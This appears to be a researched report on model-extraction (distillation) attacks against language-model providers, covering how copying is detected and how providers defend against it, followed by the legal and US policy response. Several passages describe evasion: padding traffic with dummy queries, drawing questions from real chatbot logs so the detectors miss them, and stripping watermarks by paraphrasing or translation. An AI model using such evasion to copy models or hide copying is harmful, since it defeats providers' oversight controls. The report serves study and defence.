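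Unlike a customer whose account is blocked, one who receives a subtly wrong dose, proof or piece of code won't know to complain. Individual requests also give the provider little evidence of who is copying. Javaheri and colleagues point out that a mathematician and a copier may both ask for the full steps of a proof. Mistakes are more likely when resellers mix copiers' requests with those of other customers.

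A provider can openly refuse requests in a few sensitive subjects instead of secretly altering its answers. Javaheri and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that safeguards against cybersecurity requests stopped a rival from using Claude Fable 5 to improve its own model's cybersecurity skills. Honest security researchers lose those answers too, but they know they have been refused and can look elsewhere.

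## Detecting copying in the traffic and in the finished model

Altering answers usually makes them less useful to honest customers, so a provider may prefer to leave its answers alone and look for signs of copying. It can check queries as they arrive, while there is still time to block an account, or test a rival's model after release, when the result might support an accusation. Both kinds of test must produce very few false alarms, because most of the customers and models they check won't be involved in copying.

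### Distances between queries

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector for image classifiers that compares a customer's queries with one another instead of judging each one separately. It measures the distance from each new picture to the nearest earlier picture in the same class. For ordinary customers, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. Copiers at the time often had few real pictures and made more by shifting the ones they had by a fixed step, so many of their distances were almost identical.

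Once it has 100 distances, the detector starts calculating the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, W, which is near 1 when the distances fit a bell curve and lower when they don't. It raises an alarm when W drops below a threshold. On handwritten digits, a threshold of 0.96 produced no false alarms and caught one attack after 120 queries, 20 after the attack switched from real pictures to synthetic ones. An attack from Tramèr's team began with random inputs, whose distances fit the curve well, and was not detected until query 5,560.

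The best threshold depends on how customers use the model. On traffic signs, avoiding all false alarms required a threshold of 0.87, which missed one attack. A threshold of 0.94 caught it but often raised false alarms when a car's camera sent repeated pictures of the same sign as the car approached. A copier who knows the method can also restore the bell curve by adding dummy queries. Juuti and colleagues estimate that this takes at least three to ten dummies for every useful query.

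The method works badly on text. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, applied the original version to language-model queries and found that it flagged 51.6% of ordinary users and 49.0% of copiers.

### Comparing a batch with ordinary traffic

Liu, Guo and Dong instead compare a whole batch of queries with past traffic. A small language model turns each query into a list of numbers, so that queries with similar meanings get similar lists. A function k then gives each pair of queries a similarity between 0 and 1, and the detector calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

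MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are different queries from the new batch, and y and y′ are different queries from past traffic. If both sets come from the same kind of use, the three averages are about equal and the score is near zero. Suppose ordinary queries have an average similarity of 0.50 to one another. A copier's queries, all on one subject, might average 0.70 among themselves and 0.45 with the ordinary ones. The score is then 0.70 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.30.

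The detector sets its alarm level by comparing many pairs of ordinary batches and taking the score that only 5% of the pairs exceed, so it needs no examples of copying. The table shows the results for batches of 1,500 queries, averaged over 14 combinations of copying and ordinary traffic.

| Share of the batch that came from a copier | Batches flagged |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
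| 25% or more | 100% |

Detection requires large batches when copying queries make up only a small share of the traffic. On five of the combinations, reducing the batch to 100 queries cut detection of a 5% share from 74.4% to 1.2%. The average account in the alleged Alibaba campaign had about 1,150 exchanges, too few to fill a batch of 1,500. A provider can pool several accounts, but other customers' queries may then dilute the copier's.

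The sample of past traffic also has to be free of copiers' queries. When 5% of it came from copiers, the detector flagged 62.7% of ordinary batches but only 0.3% of batches in which 5% of the traffic was copying. A provider that has unknowingly served copiers for months may find it hard to assemble a clean sample.

Neither detector works well against a copier that asks questions real people have asked. Such questions don't have the regular spacing that PRADA looks for, and as a group they resemble ordinary traffic. They are also easy to get. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), one copier took about 80% of its questions from a public collection of chatbot conversations and the rest from public test sets. The MMD detector flagged none of its 20 batches, while PRADA and a third detector, SEAT, flagged one each. The researchers also tested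 QEDKS, a copying method that generates questions from templates and from the teacher's earlier answers. The MMD detector and SEAT flagged all 20 of its batches, and PRADA flagged none. Every batch in both tests had only 50 queries, so batch size doesn't explain why the MMD detector and SEAT flagged far more batches from QEDKS.

Copiers who choose queries to look ordinary may learn less from them. In one experiment by Liu, Guo and Dong, choosing queries this way reduced detection at a 5% share from 84% to 70%, but the student's accuracy fell from 76.4% to 67.4%. Ready-made collections of real questions avoid much of this trade-off because they are natural and varied.

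### Wasting a copier's queries

A provider that suspects copying can also try to make the queries less useful. In *Let Them Steal*, Dai and Dong (2026) describe a trap, or honeypot, that leads copiers towards facts that are true but of little use, such as obsolete medical theories. For each subject, they prepared 1,500 topics and linked each one to three others. Once a session looks suspicious, the system adds to each answer a sentence that mentions one of these topics. Some copying programs choose their next question from names in the previous answer. Such a program asks about the topic, gets an accurate answer that mentions linked topics, and can use much of its query allowance on them.

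With GPT-4.1 as the teacher, the trap reduced students' agreement with the teacher by 6.2% on average across medicine, finance and law. It works less well on copiers who don't use earlier answers to choose their questions, and splitting the queries among many sessions delays it. The suspicion test is also crude. A session's score starts at 0.20 and rises by 0.15 for a question of at least eight tokens, by up to 0.15 for words such as "define" or "explain", and by up to 0.35 as the session continues. The trap activates when the score exceeds 0.60, which could easily happen to someone revising for an exam. That person would get some irrelevant sentences, which are much less harmful than a secretly wrong answer.

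The honeypot doesn't help identify the copy later. Its facts are true, so a model that outputs them could have learned them elsewhere. Invented facts would be more distinctive, but the provider would risk giving customers false information.

### Watermarks that pass to the student

A watermark hides a statistical pattern in a model's text. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, found that a student trained on watermarked text picks up a weak version of the pattern. Before the teacher writes each token, a program uses the previous two tokens and a secret key to choose a quarter of the vocabulary, called the green list. After "the red", for example, "car" might be on the list and "house" might not. The program then adds 3 to the logit of every green token. If the green tokens would together have had a 25% probability, this raises it to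 87%.

A student trained on this text sees "the red car" slightly too often and becomes slightly more likely to write it. The provider, who knows the key, can check for this by counting green tokens in the student's output. If the student never trained on the watermarked text, each token has a 25% chance of being green. The chance of finding at least S green tokens among N is then

p = Σ (N choose s) · γˢ · (1 − γ)ᴺ⁻ˢ

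where γ is 0.25 and the sum runs from s = S to N. This is the p-value, the probability of getting a result at least this strong by luck. Suppose 26% of the student's tokens are green:

| Tokens counted | Green tokens expected | Green tokens found | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 250 | 260 | 0.24 |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 2,600 | 0.011 |
| 100,000 | 25,000 | 26,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |

A preference this small is negligible evidence in 1,000 tokens but overwhelming evidence in 100,000, provided the tokens are independent. Repeated phrases are not independent evidence, and neither is text that the student copies from a watermarked prompt. Sander and colleagues therefore count each combination of tokens only once and skip those that appear in the prompt. Without the full set of rules, their test gave an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ for a model that had not been trained on watermarked text. With them,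 the average for such models was 0.42 to 0.46, close to the expected 0.5.

Researchers tested the method by having a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot write 100,000 examples, then fine-tuning an older Llama model on mixtures of watermarked and ordinary text. The table shows the smallest share of watermarked text that they could clearly detect.

| Access to the student | Provider has a record of the copier's answers | Provider has no record |
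|---|---|---|
| Can download the model | 1% (p below 10⁻³⁰) | 5% (p below 10⁻⁵) |
| Sees only its text | 1% (p below 10⁻¹⁰) | 10% (p below 10⁻⁵) |

If the provider can download the student model, it can run its own watermarked text through it and check which token the model predicts at each position. This recreates the contexts in which the student would have learned the watermark's preference for certain tokens.

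Further fine-tuning on text written by people can weaken the trace; in one case it raised the p-value from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. The trace is also weaker when more preceding tokens determine the green list, because the student sees each longer sequence less often. In one test where all the training text was watermarked, the p-value was about 10⁻¹⁰ with two preceding tokens and 0.04 with four.

Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, say that companies accusing others of distillation currently lack statistically grounded evidence. They try to leave a stronger trace for the same loss of quality. An ordinary watermark favours all green tokens equally, including ones that a student would almost never write. Their method uses a small stand-in for the student, as antidistillation sampling does, and changes each token's score in proportion to

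q · (G − L)

where q is the stand-in's probability for the token, G is 1 if the token is green and 0 if not, and L is the total probability of all green tokens. Suppose the stand-in gives two green tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, and a third token, which isn't green, 0.3. L is 0.7, so the changes are 0.18, 0.03 and −0.21. Most of the increase goes to the green token that the student is already likely to use.

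In one comparison on school mathematics problems, with the teacher's accuracy held equal, this lowered the p-value from 0.09 to 0.01. Xu and colleagues calculate p-values with a deliberately conservative formula, exp(−2n(g − γ)²), where g is the green share of n tokens. When 26% of 10,000 tokens are green, it gives 0.14, compared with 0.011 in the table above. Even with this formula, a threshold of 0.01 could flag up to one innocent model in 100, which is too many for a serious accusation without other evidence.

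Even a very low p-value wouldn't show how the developer got the text. Workers hired to write training examples sometimes use chatbots, and web crawls can pick up chatbot answers posted online, as DeepSeek says its own did. The test also can't detect training on answers that a provider sent out before it began watermarking.

### Fingerprints and names

If the provider didn't watermark its answers, it can look for a fingerprint, a set of questions on which a copy should answer like the original. DuFFin, one such method, compares the suspect's and the teacher's answers to diagnostic questions. Liu, Zhao and colleagues tried it with 508 multiple-choice questions on three students trained on a Qwen teacher's answers and four models not extracted from that teacher. The students agreed with the teacher on 25%, 25% and 47% of questions, and the other models on 28%, 36%, 55% and 71%. A student scored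 higher than one of the other models in only 2 of the 12 possible pairings, while guessing would average 6.

The model that scored 71% was Alibaba's own small Qwen chatbot, which probably shares much of the teacher's training, so it was hard for the students to beat. But the students also scored lower than a chatbot from an earlier Qwen generation. Agreement with the teacher partly reflects ability, as Stanton's team found with image classifiers.

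A model's name for itself is even weaker evidence. If a Chinese chatbot says it is Claude, its training data may well have included Claude's answers, but these could have come from public web pages or someone else's dataset. The name also doesn't show how many answers there were or whether they improved the model. A chatbot that gives its own name may still have been trained on Claude's answers, since a developer can replace "Claude" throughout the training data in seconds. A hidden instruction can also change the name, as MiniMax allegedly tried to do with Claude Code.

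### False claims of ownership

Ownership tests usually assume that the accuser is honest. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined what a dishonest accuser could do. In the schemes studied, an owner chooses a set of unusual inputs, called a trigger set, on which the owner's model and its copies should give particular answers. The owner registers the set with a timestamp. In a later dispute, a judge runs the suspect's model on the set and upholds the claim if enough answers match.

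A dishonest accuser can fill the trigger set with adversarial examples instead. These are pictures altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer, and they often fool other classifiers trained for the same task. The accuser trains several models and adjusts the pictures until all of them make the desired mistake. Models that other people train independently, even later, will probably make the same mistake.

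The researchers used this approach to claim ownership of the model behind Amazon's Rekognition service, which they had neither trained nor seen inside. The model gave the claimed answer on 68% of their 100 altered face pictures, above the 59% that was the strictest threshold they considered for one common watermarking scheme. With a more realistic threshold, false claims succeeded against all six schemes they tested. Preparing the pictures took less than 20 minutes, not counting the time to train the accuser's models.

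A judge can guard against a false claim by choosing the trigger set or by testing it on several models known to be independent. If those models also appear to be stolen, the judge rejects the claim. *FIT-Print* (2025) shows that similar false claims work against another family of fingerprints and proposes a fingerprint designed to resist them.

These experiments used image classifiers, but text watermarks have a related weakness. An accuser who tries 100,000 secret keys on an innocent model should expect about one to give a p-value below 10⁻⁵ by chance. A watermark test is therefore convincing only if the accuser can prove that they chose the key before testing the suspect model.

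### Six copying methods and ten defences

Most papers on copying and its defences use different models, questions and budgets, so their results are hard to compare. Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested six copying methods under the same conditions, normally with 1,000 queries. The teacher was a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and the students were Llama models with 8 billion. Accuracy is the average over six standard tests. Fidelity measures how similar the student's answers are in meaning to the teacher's, from about 0 for unrelated text to 1 for identical text. Repetition is the share of four-word sequences in an answer that repeat earlier ones.

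| Method | Accuracy | Fidelity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD (plain imitation) | 61.10% | 0.337 | 0.124 |
| Model Leeching | 61.05% | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| SODA | 61.12% | 0.338 | 0.122 |
| QEDKS | 59.10% | 0.349 | 0.119 |
| LoRD | 57.41% | 0.289 | 0.188 |
| GAD | 55.80% | 0.148 | 0.563 |

Model Leeching queries the teacher with fixed templates and keeps only the extracted answer, which explains how its student could match SeqKD's accuracy while sounding nothing like the teacher. SODA, LoRD and GAD add feedback on the student's own answers, but none of them clearly beat plain imitation in this test. GAD's student often repeated itself and scored 35.1% on one broad test of knowledge, compared with 58.6% for SeqKD's.

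More queries didn't help much either. As the number of queries rose from 100 to 10,000, SeqKD's accuracy stayed between 60.5% and 61.1%, while Model Leeching's fell from 61.7% to 56.3%. The four methods tested with 100 queries had almost the same fidelity, between 0.337 and 0.350. The students may therefore have learned very little from the teacher. The researchers give no scores for the student before training, so it is unclear how much of the 61% came from copying.

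The ten defences were three query detectors, three ways of altering answers, three watermark-like signals and DuFFin. For these tests, the teacher was a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters and the students had 7 billion. Altering the answers changed the students' accuracy as follows:

| Method | Ordinary answers | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.62% | 56.79% | 56.55% | 57.28% |
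| QEDKS | 63.34% | 59.83% | 63.77% | 62.56% |
| SODA | 57.68% | 58.26% | 57.48% | 57.09% |

Antidistillation sampling lowered the QEDKS student's score by 3.5 points. No other combination lowered a score by more than about one point, and two students improved slightly. The papers that introduced the defences reported far larger effects, but they mostly tested mathematical reasoning, where the students had more to learn from the teacher's working.

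The signals meant to identify a copy usually didn't survive training. Xu's method detected nothing in the SeqKD and SODA students and almost nothing in the QEDKS student. GINSEW, which hides a signal of known frequency in the teacher's word choices, gave tiny scores whether or not the training text contained the signal. With Sander's watermark, the p-value was 0.324 for the SeqKD student and 0.355 for a student trained on unmarked answers.

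The watermark test also falsely flagged a QEDKS student that had trained only on unmarked answers. The p-value was 2.6 × 10⁻⁸, which would have made an accuser almost certain that the student had trained on watermarked ones. Repeated text is one possible cause, since it also produced false alarms in Sander's experiments.

The benchmark was a hard test for the watermark. The watermark's green list depended on four tokens, a length at which the original researchers had also found only a faint trace, and the student models were trained on 1,000 answers instead of 100,000 examples. The result shows that a small copying effort can escape detection, but a much larger one might not.

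Liu, Zhao and colleagues also tested whether copiers could remove the signals by rewriting the answers before training. They used a paraphrasing program and, separately, translation from English to French and back. These are the results for SeqKD and Sander's watermark:

| Training answers | p-value | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 0.901 | 58.29% | 0.374 |
| Watermarked | 0.309 | 58.05% | 0.377 |
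| Watermarked, then paraphrased | 0.528 | 56.05% | 0.173 |
| Watermarked, then translated and back | 0.797 | 48.62% | 0.088 |

Translation moved the p-value most of the way back to its unmarked level but lowered the student's accuracy by more than nine points. The p-value before translation, 0.309, wouldn't have aroused suspicion, so a copier would have lost that accuracy without any benefit. This experiment didn't test whether rewriting can remove a strong watermark with an acceptable loss of accuracy.

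All the teachers were open models, the students were small, and the researchers didn't test any commercial service. The false-alarm rates for the query detectors come from only four ordinary batches. The largest budget, 10,000 queries, was also tiny compared with the reported campaigns, such as the one Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, which had almost 2,900 times as many exchanges. Copying on that scale gives a student much more training data, but it also gives a provider more traffic to examine and more chances to leave a watermark in the student.

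## Contracts, intellectual property and government measures

Distillation itself isn't illegal, as AsiaOne notes. A provider that can prove a rival trained on its model's answers must therefore base any legal claim on how the rival got those answers or on what the rival had agreed not to do with them.

### Terms of service

The most obvious claim is breach of contract, because customers accept the provider's terms when they open an account. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its output to develop competing models, and Anthropic's restrict training competing systems without permission. In 2025, OpenAI's business terms made exceptions for classifiers that customers kept for their own use and for fine-tuning through OpenAI's service. Google's terms for Gemini's API also barred customers from building competing models.

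Providers have seldom enforced these clauses. Lambert's *The distillation panic* (Interconnects, May 2026) identifies only one prominent case, before the recent Chinese ones, in which a provider restricted a company's accounts. Lambert thinks most startups and smaller research groups have very likely distilled from Claude, GPT or Gemini to some extent. Larger companies do it too. During Elon Musk's court case with OpenAI, Musk answered "Partly" when OpenAI's lawyer asked whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology.

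It can also be hard to tell which models the clauses cover. Lambert describes a developer who uses GPT's answers to train a small model that turns PDFs into clean text, then trains a new model on that text. It isn't clear whether the new model counts as distilled from GPT.

A contract also binds only the people who agree to it. It may not bind developers who collect a model's answers from public web pages, as LMSYS did for Vicuna. A laboratory that buys access through a reseller may never have accepted the terms, though a court might still hold it responsible for inducing the reseller to break them. Even if the provider won a lawsuit, it would have to quantify its loss and collect the money, perhaps from a company in China. Closing accounts is quicker than suing, but in the campaigns Anthropic described, new accounts replaced the banned ones within hours, according to Just Security's *The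 Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (March 2026).

### Copyright

Copyright would also apply to people who never accepted the provider's terms. But American copyright law protects only works with a human author, and the US Copyright Office doesn't consider a prompt alone enough to make someone the author of a model's answer. If an answer has no copyright owner, nobody can sue over copying it. OpenAI's terms have also assigned any rights it has in an answer to the customer, who may be the copier. The student doesn't contain the teacher's code or parameters, so the provider can't claim that the copier took those. Courts have not yet set a clear precedent on whether distilling a competitor's model infringes intellectual property, according to Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026).

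The closest ruling concerns text written by people. In September 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a fair-use defence from ROSS Intelligence, which had used Westlaw's case summaries to train a rival legal search tool. Fair use permits some copying without the owner's consent, but under this ruling it does not always cover training a competitor on protected text. The court distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI, however. Fair use also matters only when someone owns the copied text, as Westlaw's publisher owns its editors' summaries.

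### Trade secrets and computer access

Trade-secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Answers sold to any customer are hardly secret. A model's parameters are secret, but someone who trains a student model on its answers doesn't obtain them. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act also allows reverse engineering, so someone who worked out a model's width from ordinary queries might break the terms of service without violating the Act.

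Deception could change that, because the Act lists misrepresentation among the improper ways to obtain a secret. Scale could matter too. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that using a program to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website might misappropriate the secret database behind them, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A provider could make a similar argument about millions of its model's answers. Its case would be stronger for reasoning traces, which it hides from all its customers. But Just Security calls it a "novel question" whether systematically extracted outputs qualify as trade secrets.

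The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people who are entitled to look something up in a database don't break this law by doing so for a forbidden purpose. A customer with a legitimate account who trains a student model on the original model's answers is in a similar position. Someone who returns under a false name after a ban is easier to prosecute. According to Just Security, this law may fit the alleged campaigns better than trade-secret law does, but prosecutors would struggle to enforce an indictment against people in China.

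### What the White House has done

With private claims so uncertain, much of the response has come from the government. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* records that the office sent Michael Kratsios's memo, NSTM-4, to the heads of federal departments and agencies on 23 April 2026. The memo doesn't ban or punish anything. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (May 2026), it commits the administration to:

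- tell American AI companies about foreign attempts at large-scale distillation, including who is behind them;
- help the companies coordinate their defences;
- work with them on best practices;
- explore measures "to hold foreign actors accountable".

Kratsios also acknowledged that legitimate distillation is essential to AI development. The next day, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing.

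In June, President Trump signed a wider memorandum on AI and national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the companies' technology, including from "malicious distillation attacks". Neither memo is an executive order or imposes sanctions on those who copy models.

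O'Brien writes in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* that better coordination could help the companies tell copying from ordinary use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun to share information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. But in April they were still sharing little because they weren't sure how much was allowed under antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors. In 2014, American regulators said that antitrust law shouldn't block legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. The Law Reform Institute, whose employee wrote both Just Security articles, has asked for similar guidance on distillation.

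The government could also use the Entity List, a Commerce Department register of foreign organisations that American exporters need a licence to supply. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the department had not listed any Chinese developer of open models over distillation. Diplomacy seems to have contributed to the wider delay in listing Chinese companies. TechRadar's *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*, citing Reuters, reports that a government committee recommended listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but the White House held back before Trump's visit to China. As the article's title indicates, the concern about DeepSeek was its support for China's military and intelligence services, not distillation.

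The Commerce Department had already added Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, one of the six companies in the September advisory, to the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. The advisory nevertheless accuses the company of distilling American models by mid-2026. The Entity List restricts what a company can buy from American exporters, but it doesn't stop the company from reaching a chatbot through a reseller. In a joint report with the House's China committee, published on 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites a government assessment that Zhipu's latest model is the best open model yet at cyber tasks. The report includes recommendations to "impose costs on illicit extraction".

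### The bills in Congress

Two bills would create penalties aimed specifically at distillation. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 15 April. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43–0, and a vote of the full House is pending, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, or BLADE Act (U.S. Senate, 2026), on 5 August. The Senate referred it to its banking committee.

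Both bills give the government 180 days to identify foreign copiers and the resellers who help them, and create a public "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". They differ in how much discretion the government has over what to do next.

| | House bill | BLADE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Agencies vote on whether to add each company | Commerce Department must add each company |
| Freezing assets in the US | The president may do it | The president must do it |
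| Way out | No penalty is automatic | The president can waive either penalty but must justify this to Congress |

Just Security argued in May, before the BLADE Act existed, that penalties should be optional, because a president who can delay sanctions can offer to drop them if a company stops copying. The president could not make that offer if sanctions were automatic. The waiver in the BLADE Act restores some of that freedom. A third, bipartisan bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology help companies counter these campaigns (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

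Both bills define a "model extraction attack" in nearly the same way, as using a closed model's capabilities without authorisation to build or improve another model. The copier must have got around access controls, used false or unauthorised credentials, or broken terms that specifically prohibit such training. Officials can infer the copier's purpose from circumstances such as the number and timing of the queries.

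Because any one of the three is enough, the definition could cover people who deceive nobody. Suppose a British university opens a Claude account in its own name, pays its bills and trains a small chatbot on Claude's answers, which breaches Anthropic's terms. It would count as a "person of concern" because the definition includes foreign copiers from any country. Under the BLADE Act, if the Commerce Department identified the university as a copier, the government would have to add it to the Entity List and freeze its American assets unless the president intervened. An American company that did the same would face no penalty under either bill, because both apply only to foreign copiers.

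Maldonado (2026) supports the House bill but argues in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* that sanctions shouldn't depend on terms of service, which are private contracts that companies can change whenever they like. Maldonado wants Congress to target account fraud combined with systematic extraction instead, and to explicitly protect academic research, security testing and open-source development. Maldonado also wants the government to publish a summary of its evidence against each company it lists, because the accusations would probably come from AI companies. The September advisory shows why that matters, since it included American models released too late for DeepSeek to have used them as alleged.

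### Beijing's reply and the talks in Chengdu

American officials began to discuss sanctions more openly in July. Johnson (2026) reported on 22 July, in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, that a senior White House official had accused Moonshot of covertly using Claude Fable to build Kimi K3. Five days later, China's commerce ministry threatened "all necessary measures" if American action substantially harmed China's interests, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). The ministry argued that Chinese models had come out at around the same time as leading American ones. That timing doesn't rule out distillation, since a developer can learn from one American model and release its own alongside the next. The ministry also noted that nearly 200 American startups had asked Washington not to cut off access to Chinese open models.

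Chinese retaliation could do significant damage. Just Security expects the most serious response to be limits on exports of critical minerals, because the United States has little capacity to separate heavy rare earths.

At the Chengdu talks that month, Chinese regulators told Commerce Department officials that they were open to acting against intellectual property theft. The law is unsettled on whether that includes collecting a chatbot's answers in breach of the provider's terms. If the answers have no copyright owner and aren't trade secrets, collecting them may not be intellectual property theft, and China would then have no obligation to act.

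### The case for penalties

Just Security's argument for government action begins with the effect of copying on investment. American developers spend billions of dollars training their models and try to recover the money through subscriptions and API fees. They can recover it only if customers can't get the same abilities elsewhere for less. A rival that copies those abilities and gives them away reduces the return on training the next model.

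Copying also undermines chip export controls, which are meant to preserve the United States' lead over China in AI computing power. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis that puts the United States' share of the world's high-end AI computing power at about 74% and China's at about 14%. Buying Claude's answers is a way around the controls, and blocking accounts hardly discourages it because the copier loses very little when an account closes.

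Just Security proposes increasing the pressure in stages, so that companies have a reason to stop at each one:

1. The Commerce Department would add DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List. It would need only "reasonable cause to believe" that they had acted against American security or foreign policy interests, or might do so.
2. The president would issue an executive order barring American cloud companies from renting them computing power for training. The government could also sanction individual engineers and account resellers.
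3. If the copying continued, the government would freeze the companies' assets and penalise foreign cloud providers that helped them.

The size of the harm is less certain because outsiders can't easily measure how much a campaign improves a model, as Just Security concedes. It also warns that copied abilities could reach China's armed forces. Researchers have found dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models, but the contracts don't show that the useful abilities came from American models.

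Stopping the copying might also help Chinese developers in the long run. Kevin Xu of Interconnected Capital, cited by Lambert, suggests that developers who depend on answers from American models will never learn the techniques they need to take the lead. Fudan University expects a short-term shortage of good training data, followed by faster innovation. Neither offers measurements. Even if they are right, a delay of a few years could be worth a great deal to American companies.

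### Is "attack" the right word?

Lambert wants American companies to be able to stop the use of false identities and tricks that make a model reveal hidden reasoning, but objects to calling this conduct a "distillation attack" because the wrongdoing lies in how the copier gets access. Lambert would call it jailbreaking or abuse. Nearly every developer distils models, and Anthropic describes the technique as legitimate in the same announcement in which it accuses the Chinese companies. If lawmakers associate distillation itself with crime, they may write rules that restrict ordinary research.

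Such rules could do harm even without banning open models. Large companies can afford lawyers and compliance staff, but a university group might drop a project because the legal risk was unclear. Lambert expects Chinese companies to keep copying regardless of American law, so the burden could fall mainly on Western academics and small developers. Many of them build on Chinese open models, and Lambert thinks widely used replacements would take at least six months to develop.

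The word "attack" can be defended, because computer-security researchers have used it for model extraction since at least 2016, even when they copied models they had trained themselves. They use it to mean a way of getting something that an interface was supposed to withhold. But in a bill that freezes a company's assets, the word also implies guilt.

The disagreement over policy is narrower than the one over terminology. Both bills exempt training that the model's owner permits and describe it as a legitimate research method. Lambert and Maldonado both want to stop copiers who evade access controls. The hard case is a customer who registers openly and breaks only the rule against training. Congress could exclude that case from the definition without weakening the bills' response to fraudulent accounts.

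### The charge of hypocrisy

Critics also point out that American developers trained their own models on other people's work without permission. A group of authors sued Anthropic for allegedly downloading about 7 million pirated books. In June 2025, a court in California found that training on lawfully acquired books could be fair use but let the claims over pirated copies go ahead. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement that September. After Anthropic accused the Chinese laboratories in February 2026, Musk called the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale".

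Just Security replies that authors can sue American companies in American courts, as they sued Anthropic, while Chinese laboratories are largely out of reach. It also points to the use of tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts. It argues that the government has a duty to protect national security regardless of how the companies have behaved.

This answer is convincing where copiers used false identities, but much less so where they broke terms of service, because Just Security acknowledges that American developers may have broken websites' terms when they collected training data. The bills also would not sanction American distillers, including xAI. Congress could justify the difference on the grounds that OpenAI can sue xAI in the United States, but sanctions would then depend on who did the copying and where they are, as well as what they did.

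### Open models as lawful teachers

Developers can avoid most of these disputes by choosing a teacher whose owner publishes its parameters under a licence that allows training on its outputs. They can run such a model on their own computers, without opening an account with a provider or accepting its access rules. According to Lambert, Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open models, and the Olmo models were distilled from a mixture of open and closed ones. Both bills protect only closed models, so distilling an open one wouldn't count as an "attack".

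Cursor built Composer 2 by further training the published parameters of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so it had no need to imitate Kimi's answers. This is different from distillation, although Fudan University gives it as an example of Americans distilling Chinese models. Cursor says Kimi accounted for about a quarter of the computing power behind the finished model. The company did not mention Kimi at first, and developers discovered the connection from a model name in the API's responses. Cursor can fairly be criticized for not crediting Kimi sooner, but the omission doesn't show that it evaded any access controls.

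Whether distilling an open model is lawful still depends on its licence. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. American sanctions could also interfere with permission a Chinese developer has given. If the US government froze Moonshot's assets, American companies could no longer pay it for a licence. Just Security expects "hard questions" even for companies that have built products on Chinese models with permissive licences.
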